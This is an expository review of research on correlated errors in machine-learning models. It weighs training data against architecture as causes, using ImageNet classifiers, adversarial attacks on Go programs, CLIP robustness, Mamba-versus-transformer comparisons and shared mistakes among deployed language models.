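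One pair differed in both dataset and objective. The ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate, and ALIGN, a model trained to match images with text, was 75.5% accurate. Combining their answers raised accuracy to 83.4%. At least one of the two models must have been right on nearly all the images that the combination classified correctly, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.6 or lower. The two models still shared many errors, but fewer than the networks trained on halves of ImageNet did.

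The differences between models trained on different datasets also had a pattern. CLIP, another model trained on images and text from the web, did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture also had different strengths, but not in particular classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's pattern comes from its separately collected dataset, which is plausible because a collection with more pictures of tools than of birds should produce errors that depend on the class. However, the models trained on a different dataset often had a different objective too.

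*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* tests the effect of the data more directly by keeping the architecture fixed. The paper proposes that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same images. If so, changing the dataset should reduce agreement more than changing the architecture, unless the new architecture is too limited to learn the shortcut. The table gives each network's kappa with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for five kinds of unusual test image. Stylized-ImageNet is ImageNet with the photographs repainted in the textures of paintings. BagNet-9 is a convolutional network that uses only small patches of the image, without information about how they fit together.

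| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised images | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, trained on ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

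On all five tests, changing the dataset reduced agreement more than switching to VGG-16 did, though the difference was tiny on silhouettes. This is good evidence that the training data influence which unusual images a network gets wrong. But BagNet-9, which had the same training data as the ordinary ResNet-50, had a slightly lower average kappa (0.28) than the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet (0.31). Differences in accuracy may explain part of both drops.

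Whether data or architecture seems to matter more therefore depends on the size of each change. Using a different half of ImageNet or a different ordinary convolutional network hardly affects the errors. Repainting every photograph or restricting the network to small patches of each image has a large effect.

#### A shared failure that new training images partly repaired

In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) measured how much model failures overlap and then tried to repair them. For pairs drawn from 40 ImageNet models, they divided the number of images both models missed by the number at least one missed. This ratio was typically over 80% within a model family and above 40% across all the models. If two models each missed a quarter of the images and their errors were independent, the ratio would be about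 14%.

A family in this comparison can include more than one architecture. The CLIP family, one of the examples of overlap above 80%, includes both ResNets and vision transformers. Evidently, models with quite different architectures can share most of their errors because they share a dataset and objective.

Chegini and Feizi suspected that many failures came from unusual backgrounds, such as a wallet in a jungle. They generated artificial photographs of objects in the backgrounds where a model had failed, added them to the training images and retrained the model's final layer. For a ResNet-50, this corrected 27.2% of a separate set of failures. Artificial photographs without those backgrounds corrected 10.7%. Photographs based on the failures of a single ResNet also helped other ResNets, and corrected 21.1% of this ResNet-50's failures.

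Missing backgrounds in the training data therefore seem to be part of the cause. But retraining raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary test images only from 76.3% to 76.7%. If it had also corrected 27% of the errors on those images without causing new ones, accuracy should have risen by about six percentage points. Retraining probably caused nearly as many errors as it corrected.

### Shared features and shared errors

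An image could also be easy or hard to classify because of how common its patterns are in the training data. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the photographs that networks classified most confidently contained few of the patterns the networks had learned, and these were mostly common. Photographs classified less confidently contained more patterns, many of them rare. The most confidently classified photographs tended to show typical views of an object, while the others included odd angles and unusual examples.

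Jiang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this. A network learns some of the available patterns, classifies an image correctly if it knows at least one pattern in it, and otherwise guesses between two classes. Suppose there are $t$ patterns of some kind, the network has learned $c$ of them, and the image contains $n$ of them, all chosen at random. The probability that it knows none of the patterns in the image is

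$$\binom{t-c}{n}\bigg/\binom{t}{n}.$$

With Jiang and colleagues' starting values, a network learns 7 of the 20 common patterns for a class and 3 of the 180 rare ones. A typical image contains 5 common patterns, and an unusual image contains 10 rare ones. The network has then learned none of the patterns in 8% of the typical images and 84% of the unusual ones. Networks trained with different seeds learn different patterns, but nearly all of them will do poorly on the same group of images, the unusual ones. In this model, adding training images that contain the rare patterns would make that group easier to classify, so the training data is a cause of its difficulty.

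Jiang and colleagues measured how shared errors relate to shared patterns in real networks. For each pair of networks, they counted the patterns the two had in common and calculated the shared error, which is the number of times both made the same mistake divided by their average number of mistakes. Among networks with the same architecture, the lowest shared error values rose almost steadily with the number of shared patterns. Even the lowest was at least 35%, far above chance for a task with ten classes.

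They repeated the comparison with 24 convolutional architectures. Pairs that shared many patterns again shared many errors. Pairs that shared between four and eleven patterns varied widely in how many errors they shared. The difference was clearest among pairs that shared only one to three patterns, most of which shared far fewer errors than any pair with the same architecture.

This suggests that a shared architecture keeps errors similar even when networks learn fairly different patterns. But the models with different architectures came from another collection and may have had different training recipes. The patterns are also measured from a network's internal activity, so two networks may share them because their training images are similar, their architectures are similar, or both.

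Networks trained on 10,000 images generally shared fewer errors than networks trained on 45,000. All the samples came from the same 50,000 images, so two of the larger samples had about 90% of their images in common, and two of the smaller ones only about 20%. The networks trained on smaller samples may have shared fewer errors because they had fewer training images in common, or because they had less training data, which lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 67.9%.

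### Ten models and two kinds of vine

The study by Faghih and colleagues is a good test of how to interpret a shared failure because the models' errors are so concentrated. The data came from an aerial picture of farmland in the Salinas Valley in California. Each pixel records the brightness of the ground at 204 wavelengths, and a model has to assign each pixel to one of 16 types of land cover. The ten models ranged from a linear classifier and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to a transformer and a convolutional network. The study tried the same number of settings for each model.

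Faghih and colleagues kept the training pixels apart from the test pixels because neighbouring pixels in a field are nearly identical. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two models' errors was 0.471 across all models and 0.537 among the four strongest. Every model misclassified the same 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels on all five seeds.

With one of the seeds, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, for a total of 17,790 wrong answers. In 14,842 of these, the model mistook class 8 for class 15, while only 424 were the opposite mistake. The standard list for this dataset calls class 8 "grapes untrained" and class 15 "vineyard untrained", where "untrained" means the vines do not grow along a trellis.

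Faghih and colleagues attribute the confusion to ambiguity in the measurements. Two plots of untrained vines could easily reflect light in nearly the same way. The two classes are never close enough in the picture for a model to see both at once, so the models were not confused by pixels from a neighbouring field. Ambiguity would also explain why such different models fail on the same pixels. Suppose that 30% of the pixels with some set of readings $x$ are class 8 and 70% are class 15. Every good model will answer "class 15" and be wrong on the same 30%. In general, if $\eta(x)$ is the probability that such a pixel belongs to class 8, no model that sees only these readings can have an error rate on them below

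$$\min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\}.$$

More training pixels of the same kind would give a better estimate of $\eta(x)$ but would not lower this limit. Lowering it would require new information, such as a picture from another season. A wider view of the surrounding land might also help in principle, though it lowered the scores of the two models Faghih and colleagues tried it on.

Ambiguity is the most likely single explanation, but two of the results suggest that a gap in the training data may contribute. The first is the direction of the mistakes. Class 8 is the larger of the two classes, and a model that cannot tell them apart usually does best by choosing the more common one. Models should therefore mistake class 15 for class 8 more often than the reverse, but in nearly all the universal errors they mistake class 8 for class 15. Perhaps some fields of class 8 look unusual, and the training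 set had no similar field. New seeds would not reveal this, because all five used the same training pixels.

The second result comes from splitting the same picture at random, which put training pixels next to many of the test pixels. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here saw only the 204 readings for each pixel, scored 0.967 out of 1 with the random split and 0.813 with the separated one. If the readings could not distinguish the classes, nearby training pixels should have helped much less. However, the score gives all 16 classes equal weight, so it could reach 0.967 with the two vine classes at only about 0.74 each and the other fourteen perfect. Much of the confusion may therefore have remained.

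The overlap between the ten models' errors cannot settle this, because all ten were trained on the same pixels and tested on the same test set. Overlap on a fixed test set often measures how hard the test data is, which is not necessarily due to the training data. Separate scores for the two vine classes under the random split would be more informative. If the models still confuse the two classes when the training set includes pixels from the same fields, the measurements are probably ambiguous. If the confusion mostly disappears, the original training set probably lacked examples of those fields, and adding some would help.

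## Experiments that change the architecture or the data alone

A *matched swap* is an experiment that changes either the data or the architecture and holds the other fixed. Retraining the ten vine classifiers with pixels from the missing fields would be one example. If the failure disappears after a matched swap, there are far fewer possible reasons than in a comparison of released models, which usually differ in several ways.

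If the failure persists after the swap, the result rules out only the part that changed as the cause, and only if the failure rate could have changed measurably. If both models fail on almost every question, even a fairly large effect of the architecture could go unnoticed.

### A losing pattern in Go

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and can capture each other's groups of stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

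In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays much better than any human, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

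Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, this *cyclic attack* won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are also superhuman. A player this poor should win almost no games against them, so even these low rates are evidence of transfer. The programs were more vulnerable than these rates suggest, because the attacker planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people used it to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

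All these programs probably used convolutional networks, so the architecture was an obvious possible cause of their failures. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for larger groups.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and following a similar training recipe. Like KataGo, the transformer learned by *self-play*, using only games against itself, so it could not have picked up the weakness by imitating KataGo's games. It was weaker than a convolutional network with the same amount of search, but Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

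The transformer was vulnerable too. An attacker with extra training against it won 78% of games when the transformer searched 65,536 visits per move, which shows how serious the weakness is. The original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Those wins are more direct evidence of a shared weakness, because this attacker had never played against a transformer. The amounts of search differ, so the gap between the two win rates doesn't measure the benefit of the extra training. The transformer also misjudged ring-shaped groups on boards as small as 11 by 11.

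The failure can therefore occur without convolutions, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would avoid it. That doesn't show that the data caused it. The experiment did not hold the data strictly fixed, because a self-play program generates its own training games and a new architecture will play different ones. The procedure for generating the games stayed the same, and Tseng and colleagues consider it a likely cause. A program whose only opponent has the same blind spots may rarely face a position that exposes them. If so, the procedure leaves important examples out of the games, and the failure has both a data cause and another shared cause, the procedure itself.

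KataGo's developer has in effect tested part of this explanation by changing the training games. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. Wang and colleagues found that the original attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though the network searched only 32 visits per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing ring-shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues later tested a network that had more than twice as much training on such positions, and a new attacker won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

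Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender partly on games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The final defender reliably beat the eight earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the ninth, even at 65,536 visits. Human players see only subtle differences between the attacks and find them about equally hard to defend against.

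Missing examples are probably part of the cause, since adding them stopped the original attack and made new versions take more compute to find. But if they were the whole cause, this much training should have enabled the networks to handle minor variations. Something else seems to prevent them from learning the general idea of a ring-shaped group. It could be self-play, or a limitation that convolutional networks and transformers share. Training a player against a varied population of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as a possible defence, would be one way to find out.

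### Photographs, captions and training objectives

Data and training procedure are easier to separate for image classifiers because the photographs exist before training starts. In the comparison of ImageNet models by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, models trained on a different dataset often also had a different objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separated dataset from objective in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

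Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while the original CLIP models lose only about 6. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web, so its smaller drop could come from the images, the text, the training objective or the amount of data.

More accurate models tend to do better on both tests, which complicates the comparison. Fang and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, $\beta$, that predicts an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on new kinds of image from its accuracy on the ordinary test. They then measured how far another model $f$ lies above that curve:

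$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

If ImageNet classifiers with 70% accuracy on the ordinary test typically get 58% on the new one, a model that gets 70% on the ordinary test and 64% on the new one has a $\rho$ of 6 points. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of the same dataset lowers accuracy but leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain CLIP's advantage.

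To test the effect of the text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs and text with CLIP's objective, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both models lay close to the same curve, and neither came near the robustness of the original CLIP. The text and the objective made almost no difference to robustness when the photographs and the image network were the same.

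They then did the reverse and trained a model without a language component on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned photographs. A vision transformer learned first from the images alone, then from class labels that a simple program found by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new kinds of image. The same architecture trained with CLIP's method scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models were more robust than ImageNet-trained models of the same accuracy.

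This is good evidence that the choice of photographs causes much of the difference in robustness. Fang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the greater diversity of the larger web collections, but ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways, and the experiments did not vary diversity alone. The networks also changed from a ResNet-50 in the first experiment to a vision transformer in the second, but this is probably a minor problem because the developers of CLIP had already found that architecture had little effect on its robustness.

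### Average loss and individual words

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, took up the same approach for language models. They measured *loss*, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. For each combination of data, architecture and other settings, they collected saved versions of models from throughout training, over 6,000 in all. They then fitted a curve that relates a model's loss on one dataset, $L_x$, to its loss on another, $L_y$:

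$$L_y\approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y.$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. If a change makes a model better or worse but keeps it on the same curve, the relation between its performance on the two datasets does not change.

Changing the training data moved the curves substantially, while changing the tokenizer moved them slightly and changing the architecture hardly moved them. The architectures included transformers and Mamba, a *state-space model*. A transformer's attention can refer back to every earlier token directly, whereas a state-space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Model size and optimiser settings made almost no difference, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues left out one optimiser with which most models failed to train.

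They also compared individual models of about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. The table gives the average loss on test questions.

| Training data | Mamba | Llama (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching between Mamba and Llama changed the loss by at most 0.16, while switching the data changed it by up to 0.87. However, some transformers trained by other researchers did not fall on the expected curves. These models used the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this design choice as a possible reason but did not test it.

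Two models with similar losses can fail on different inputs. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first five of ten questions and 0.1 on the rest, and a second model does the opposite. Both have an average loss of about 1.2, but they never fail on the same question. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether architectures with similar losses also behave alike.

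In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network) models with six seeds each. For each seed, the three models used the same tokenizer and trained on the same passages of web text at the same steps. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the probabilities that any two models gave to words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed.

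This is much stronger evidence of similar behaviour than similar average losses, but high correlations are easy to get for words, because any competent model gives more probability to "the" than to "theorem" in most places. At one stage early in training, three simple quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions: the word's overall frequency, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Models could agree on all of this and still fail differently on rarer or harder questions.

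The models also learned in a similar order. Their predictions first came to resemble overall word frequencies and then the frequencies of longer and longer sequences. Later in training, the models still gave common words more probability than the preceding words justified. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in transformers trained on the Pile, a different collection of text. They suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause, which would be another shared cause. But they did not vary that task, and both collections are mostly English text with similar word frequencies, so a data cause is still possible. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with at most 169 million parameters, and learned from only about 2 billion tokens.

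### Missing facts and planted falsehoods

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) later compared the failures of transformers and Mamba models directly. It used five pairs of released models with between 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters, each pairing a Pythia transformer with a Mamba model of similar size. All ten models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. The models in a pair differ mainly in whether they use attention, though some training settings and other parts of the networks differ too.

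The first test gave the two largest models 200 questions about obscure facts. Each model answered three correctly, and both made factual errors on 182 of the same questions. This looks like an impressive overlap, but chance would produce it. Pythia made 187 factual errors in total and Mamba made 195, so the expected overlap between independent errors is

$$\frac{187\times195}{200}\approx182.$$

The swap therefore left the failure rate about the same, but there is no sign that the two models failed particular questions for a common reason. Both scores are so close to zero that luck could have explained even a doubling of correct answers from three to six. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge this floor effect. The Pile may contain too little about these facts, or models of this size may be unable to store them, and this test varied neither the data nor the model size.

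For the second test, Sadi and colleagues used false versions of 111 well-known facts, such as a statement that the capital of Australia is Sydney. They placed each one among unrelated true statements in a text of 9 or 31 lines. With two lengths and three positions, this gave 666 questions. The table shows how many times each model repeated the falsehood.

| Size of Pythia / Mamba | Pythia | Mamba |
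|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 312 | 271 |
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 |

Sadi and colleagues do not interpret the smallest pair, because those models often could not find a planted statement. In the other four pairs, Pythia repeated the falsehood more often than Mamba, which usually gave the correct answer when it did not repeat the falsehood. So one failure changed with the architecture and the other apparently did not, even though the data and tokenizer were the same in both tests.

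An easier test would have hidden the difference between the two largest models. In a pilot with 24 facts and short texts, both 2.8B models repeated the falsehood on all 72 questions, a ceiling effect that is the counterpart of the floor effect in the first test. Someone who saw only those results would have concluded that the swap had no effect on the failure.

Mamba might have ignored the falsehoods because it could not find them in the text. To check this, Sadi and colleagues planted true statements about facts that the models had not known. In the longer texts, the largest Mamba model used these statements correctly for 7 of 8 facts, and the 790M model did so for all 14. The control is weakest for the 1.4B model, where the gap between Mamba and Pythia is largest, because that model had only six unknown facts and got four of them right. Mamba might also have repeated fewer falsehoods because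 it knew more of the facts to begin with. But when they kept only facts that both of the largest models knew, Pythia still repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 questions with longer texts, compared with 210 for Mamba.

It is less clear which architecture was failing. Before each question, the models saw two worked examples with an instruction to answer only from the text, so a model that follows the instruction should give the planted answer. Mamba's answers are more accurate about the world, but this may be because it is worse at using the text. Sadi and colleagues accept that Mamba may read a statement less reliably when it conflicts with something it already knows. In the largest pair, Mamba's rate fell from 93.7% with 9 lines to 76.3% with 31, which would be expected if its summary of the text became less reliable with length. This does not explain the result for the 1.4B model, whose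 rate was low at both lengths.

Mamba's rate with longer texts was 50.8%, 70.9%, 29.4% and 76.3%, from the smallest model to the largest. There was only one model per architecture at each size, so chance differences in training could explain part of this erratic pattern. All four gaps are in the same direction, which is better evidence that the architecture matters than any single gap.

### Looking up a value in the text

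Controlled experiments on *associative recall* provide clearer evidence of an architecture cause. In this task, a model reads a list of paired symbols and then has to give the partner of one symbol. For example, the right response to "C" after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" is "3".

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures from scratch on the same 100,032 lists of 32 pairs. They tried a range of learning rates for each architecture, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the large differences. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for networks of different widths (the number of internal values per token). Attention is the transformer, Based combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and Arora and colleagues class the others as state-space models.

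| Architecture | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Based | 21.8% | 92.0% | 98.5% |
| Mamba | 6.5% | 74.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 1.1% | 66.7% | 84.8% |
| Hyena | 0.1% | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| H3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

H3 had the same training examples as the transformer and still failed almost completely at every width, so its failure has an architecture cause. At width 16, all six designs did badly. Someone who tested only that width would have seen the failure transfer across very different architectures and might have blamed the examples, although wider versions of several designs can learn the task from them.

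Arora and colleagues also found that Mamba needs its short convolution for this task. In each layer, this convolution mixes each token with the three before it, ahead of the main calculation. When they removed it, or shortened it so that each token was mixed only with itself, Mamba failed. A convolution covering two tokens was enough to make Mamba work again, presumably because each symbol's partner is the next token. A short convolution is not enough by itself, since Hyena has one and still does badly.

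The convolution mattered less in a second task, in which related symbols formed a tree and could be far apart. Mamba performed best overall. Even without the convolution, it gave the right answer a probability of 93.4% at width 256, compared with 92.2% for Based. Removing a component can therefore cause a serious failure on one kind of data but do little harm on another.

Different architectures can also solve the same task in different ways. Arora and colleagues damaged one symbol in the input, then restored the network's original internal activity at different positions to find where it stored the pairing. The transformer stored it at the second symbol of the pair, while most of the successful Mamba networks passed the information to the first symbol of the next pair. So two models that both answer correctly may be vulnerable to different changes in the input. These were small networks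 trained on artificial lists, and the size of the gaps may not carry over to large language models.

### Two failures of pretrained transformers

Changing one transformer's training data can separate failures that look much the same across released models. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models a list of symbols and asked for the symbol next to a given one. Every model was better at finding the symbol to the right than the one to the left. Copying a list forwards was also easier than copying it backwards. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from two developers, so this failure clearly transfers.

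Transformers also have trouble when symbols repeat. To copy "A B A C", a model can find the symbol it has just written in the input and write whatever follows it. But "A" has two successors, so the model has to keep track of which "A" it has reached. When Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, nearly all the errors began after tokens with more than one successor. This failure also appeared in both families of models.

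Theory suggests that the two failures have different causes. Veitsman and colleagues used a simple programming language designed to represent what transformers can learn to do on inputs longer than their training examples. They proved that if the language has a program for finding the symbol to the right, it also has one for finding the symbol to the left. The architecture therefore gives no reason for the difference between the two directions. But the language has no program for copying lists with repeated symbols, or for finding the neighbour of a repeated symbol's *last* occurrence. Earlier experiments suggest that transformers do not learn to do these tasks reliably on longer inputs, although this part of the theory has not been proved.

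To test the predictions, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task with lists of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on lists of 101 to 200 tokens. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, and accuracy was perfect on the tasks the theory classes as learnable. On the other tasks, accuracy fell on the longer lists, even though they counted only training runs in which the model had learned the training lists almost perfectly.

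Practice removed the disadvantage on the left without any change to the architecture, so the disadvantage has a data cause. Veitsman and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Some parts of a transformer's attention pick out the symbol after an earlier match, and others pick out the symbol before the match. The second kind was weaker after ordinary pretraining, and practice at backward copying strengthened it. When the researchers disabled the second kind in the fine-tuned model, accuracy at backward copying fell to zero, while forward copying was unaffected.

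The evidence that the architecture causes the other failure is less direct. This data change did not remove it, but a different one might. For example, training on lists of 200 tokens would probably raise the length at which errors begin. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only one model and did not train a different architecture on the same lists. If another architecture could copy the longer lists after the same training, that would be much better evidence that the transformer architecture causes the failure.

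## Shared errors among deployed language models

Outsiders can usually compare commercial language models only by their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, and from 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes commercial models.

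For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

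This measure depends only on whether two models give the same wrong answer when both miss a question, whereas kappa depends on how often they miss the same questions.

The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose instead that a model that errs picks the most tempting option 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time. Two models that choose independently will then agree with probability

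$$0.75^2+0.15^2+0.10^2=0.595,$$

which is almost exactly the Helm average. This is the same effect as when inputs differ in difficulty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to the right one. An option could be tempting because a misconception is common in web text, or because the person who wrote the question meant it to mislead.

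Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes account of both the questions missed and the answers given. It also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so a model that narrowly prefers one option does not count as completely different from a model that narrowly prefers another. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the two models' probabilities for option $o$. Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the average over questions of

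$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and every question has $n$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}.$$

The score is then $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$, as for kappa. Suppose two models are always certain of their answers, are right on 70% of four-option questions, and miss the same 30%. Chance agreement ($c_{\text{exp}}$) is 0.52. Kappa is 1 whether the models always choose the same wrong options or always choose different ones, but this score is 1 in the first case and 0.375 in the second.

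The formula still assumes that all questions are equally hard and that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so the score can be above zero even if the models have no flaw in common.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a model pair adds to its agreement on wrong answers when the other features stay the same. The table gives the results in percentage points.

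| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| One model is a standard deviation more accurate than average | +1.4 or +1.3 | +5.5 or +5.4 |
| Extra if both are | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Two models that are each a standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.6 points more often on Helm.

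The 7.6 points for architecture are not a clean estimate of its effect, because two models count as having the same architecture whenever they have the same label in the software that runs them. More than 30 of the models have a Qwen2 label and exactly 14.77 billion parameters. Judging by their names, most are variants that different people made from one Qwen model, so they share starting weights and nearly all their training data as well as an architecture. The Llama label covers models by DeepSeek and the developer of Falcon as well as Meta's own. Two variants of Microsoft's Phi-3 have a Mistral label, so they misleadingly count as a different architecture from Phi-3 itself.

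It is more surprising that models with higher accuracy share more errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This may be because developers are converging on the same data and methods, but faulty test questions could also explain some of the trend.

Suppose that 3% of a test's answer keys are wrong and that every competent model gives the true answer to those questions. Two weaker models both miss another 27% of the test, and two stronger models both miss another 7%. On these genuine errors, the models in each pair give the same wrong answer half the time. The weaker pair then agrees on $(3+13.5)/30$, or 55%, of its shared errors, and the stronger pair on $(3+3.5)/10$, or 65%. The stronger models are no more alike than the weaker ones, but they agree more often because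 faulty questions make up more of their shared errors.

Sharing a developer seems to add fairly little to the overlap. The table compares how strongly models' records of right and wrong answers correlate in Chen's study and in *LLMs as a Jury* by Liu (2026).

| Test | Same model asked repeatedly | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, average of five tests | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
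| Chen, mixture of easier tests | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder test of general knowledge | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Even the small gap in Liu's averages between same-family and different-family models is unreliable. On three of the five tests, models from different families had the higher correlation, and much of the average gap comes from a mathematics contest with only 30 questions. So most of the overlap between two models of one family also exists between models of different families. The cause is probably the questions or something that many developers' models share.

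### Questions that every model misses

People who combine several models hope that at least one will be right when the others are wrong. How often this can work is limited by the *all-wrong rate*, $\beta$, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. Chen measured it for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 questions from a mathematics test, so $\beta$ was 5.2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was about 2.3%.

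Pairwise correlations alone cannot determine how often all the models get the same question wrong. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer four questions. The table lists which models get each question wrong in two cases.

| Question | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in the first case and 25% in the second.

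To make a prediction, Chen therefore assumed that each language model has a hidden score on every question and fails if the score is below some cutoff. The scores follow a bell curve, with correlations chosen to match the observed pairs as closely as possible. A simpler version, with one correlation for all pairs, fitted pairs of models exactly but predicted too few questions that every model got wrong as the pool grew. With all 67 models, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

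Chen explains the excess with a group of questions that defeat every model at once. If these make up a share $\pi$ of the test, and models otherwise fail independently with probability $\alpha$, then for $m$ models

$$\beta=\pi+(1-\pi)\alpha^m.$$

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves $\pi$ unchanged. If $\pi$ is 5% and $\alpha$ is 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, while ten or more all fail on about 5%.

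Such questions could involve a fact missing from every model's training data, but a wrong answer key would have the same effect. The predicted 2.3% corresponds to seven or eight of the 330 questions, so nine or ten faulty questions would account for the whole excess. Chen does not report checking the 17 questions for faults. Grading can also introduce errors. An earlier version of Chen's grading program misread long answers, which made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points, but Chen corrected this before calculating the figures above.

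Chen used a better safeguard against faulty grading in a programming test, keeping a problem only if the grader accepted a known correct solution. This left 63 problems, and all 18 models still failed five of them (7.9%). A faulty grader is a less likely explanation for these failures, although five is a small number and the grader might still reject other correct solutions.

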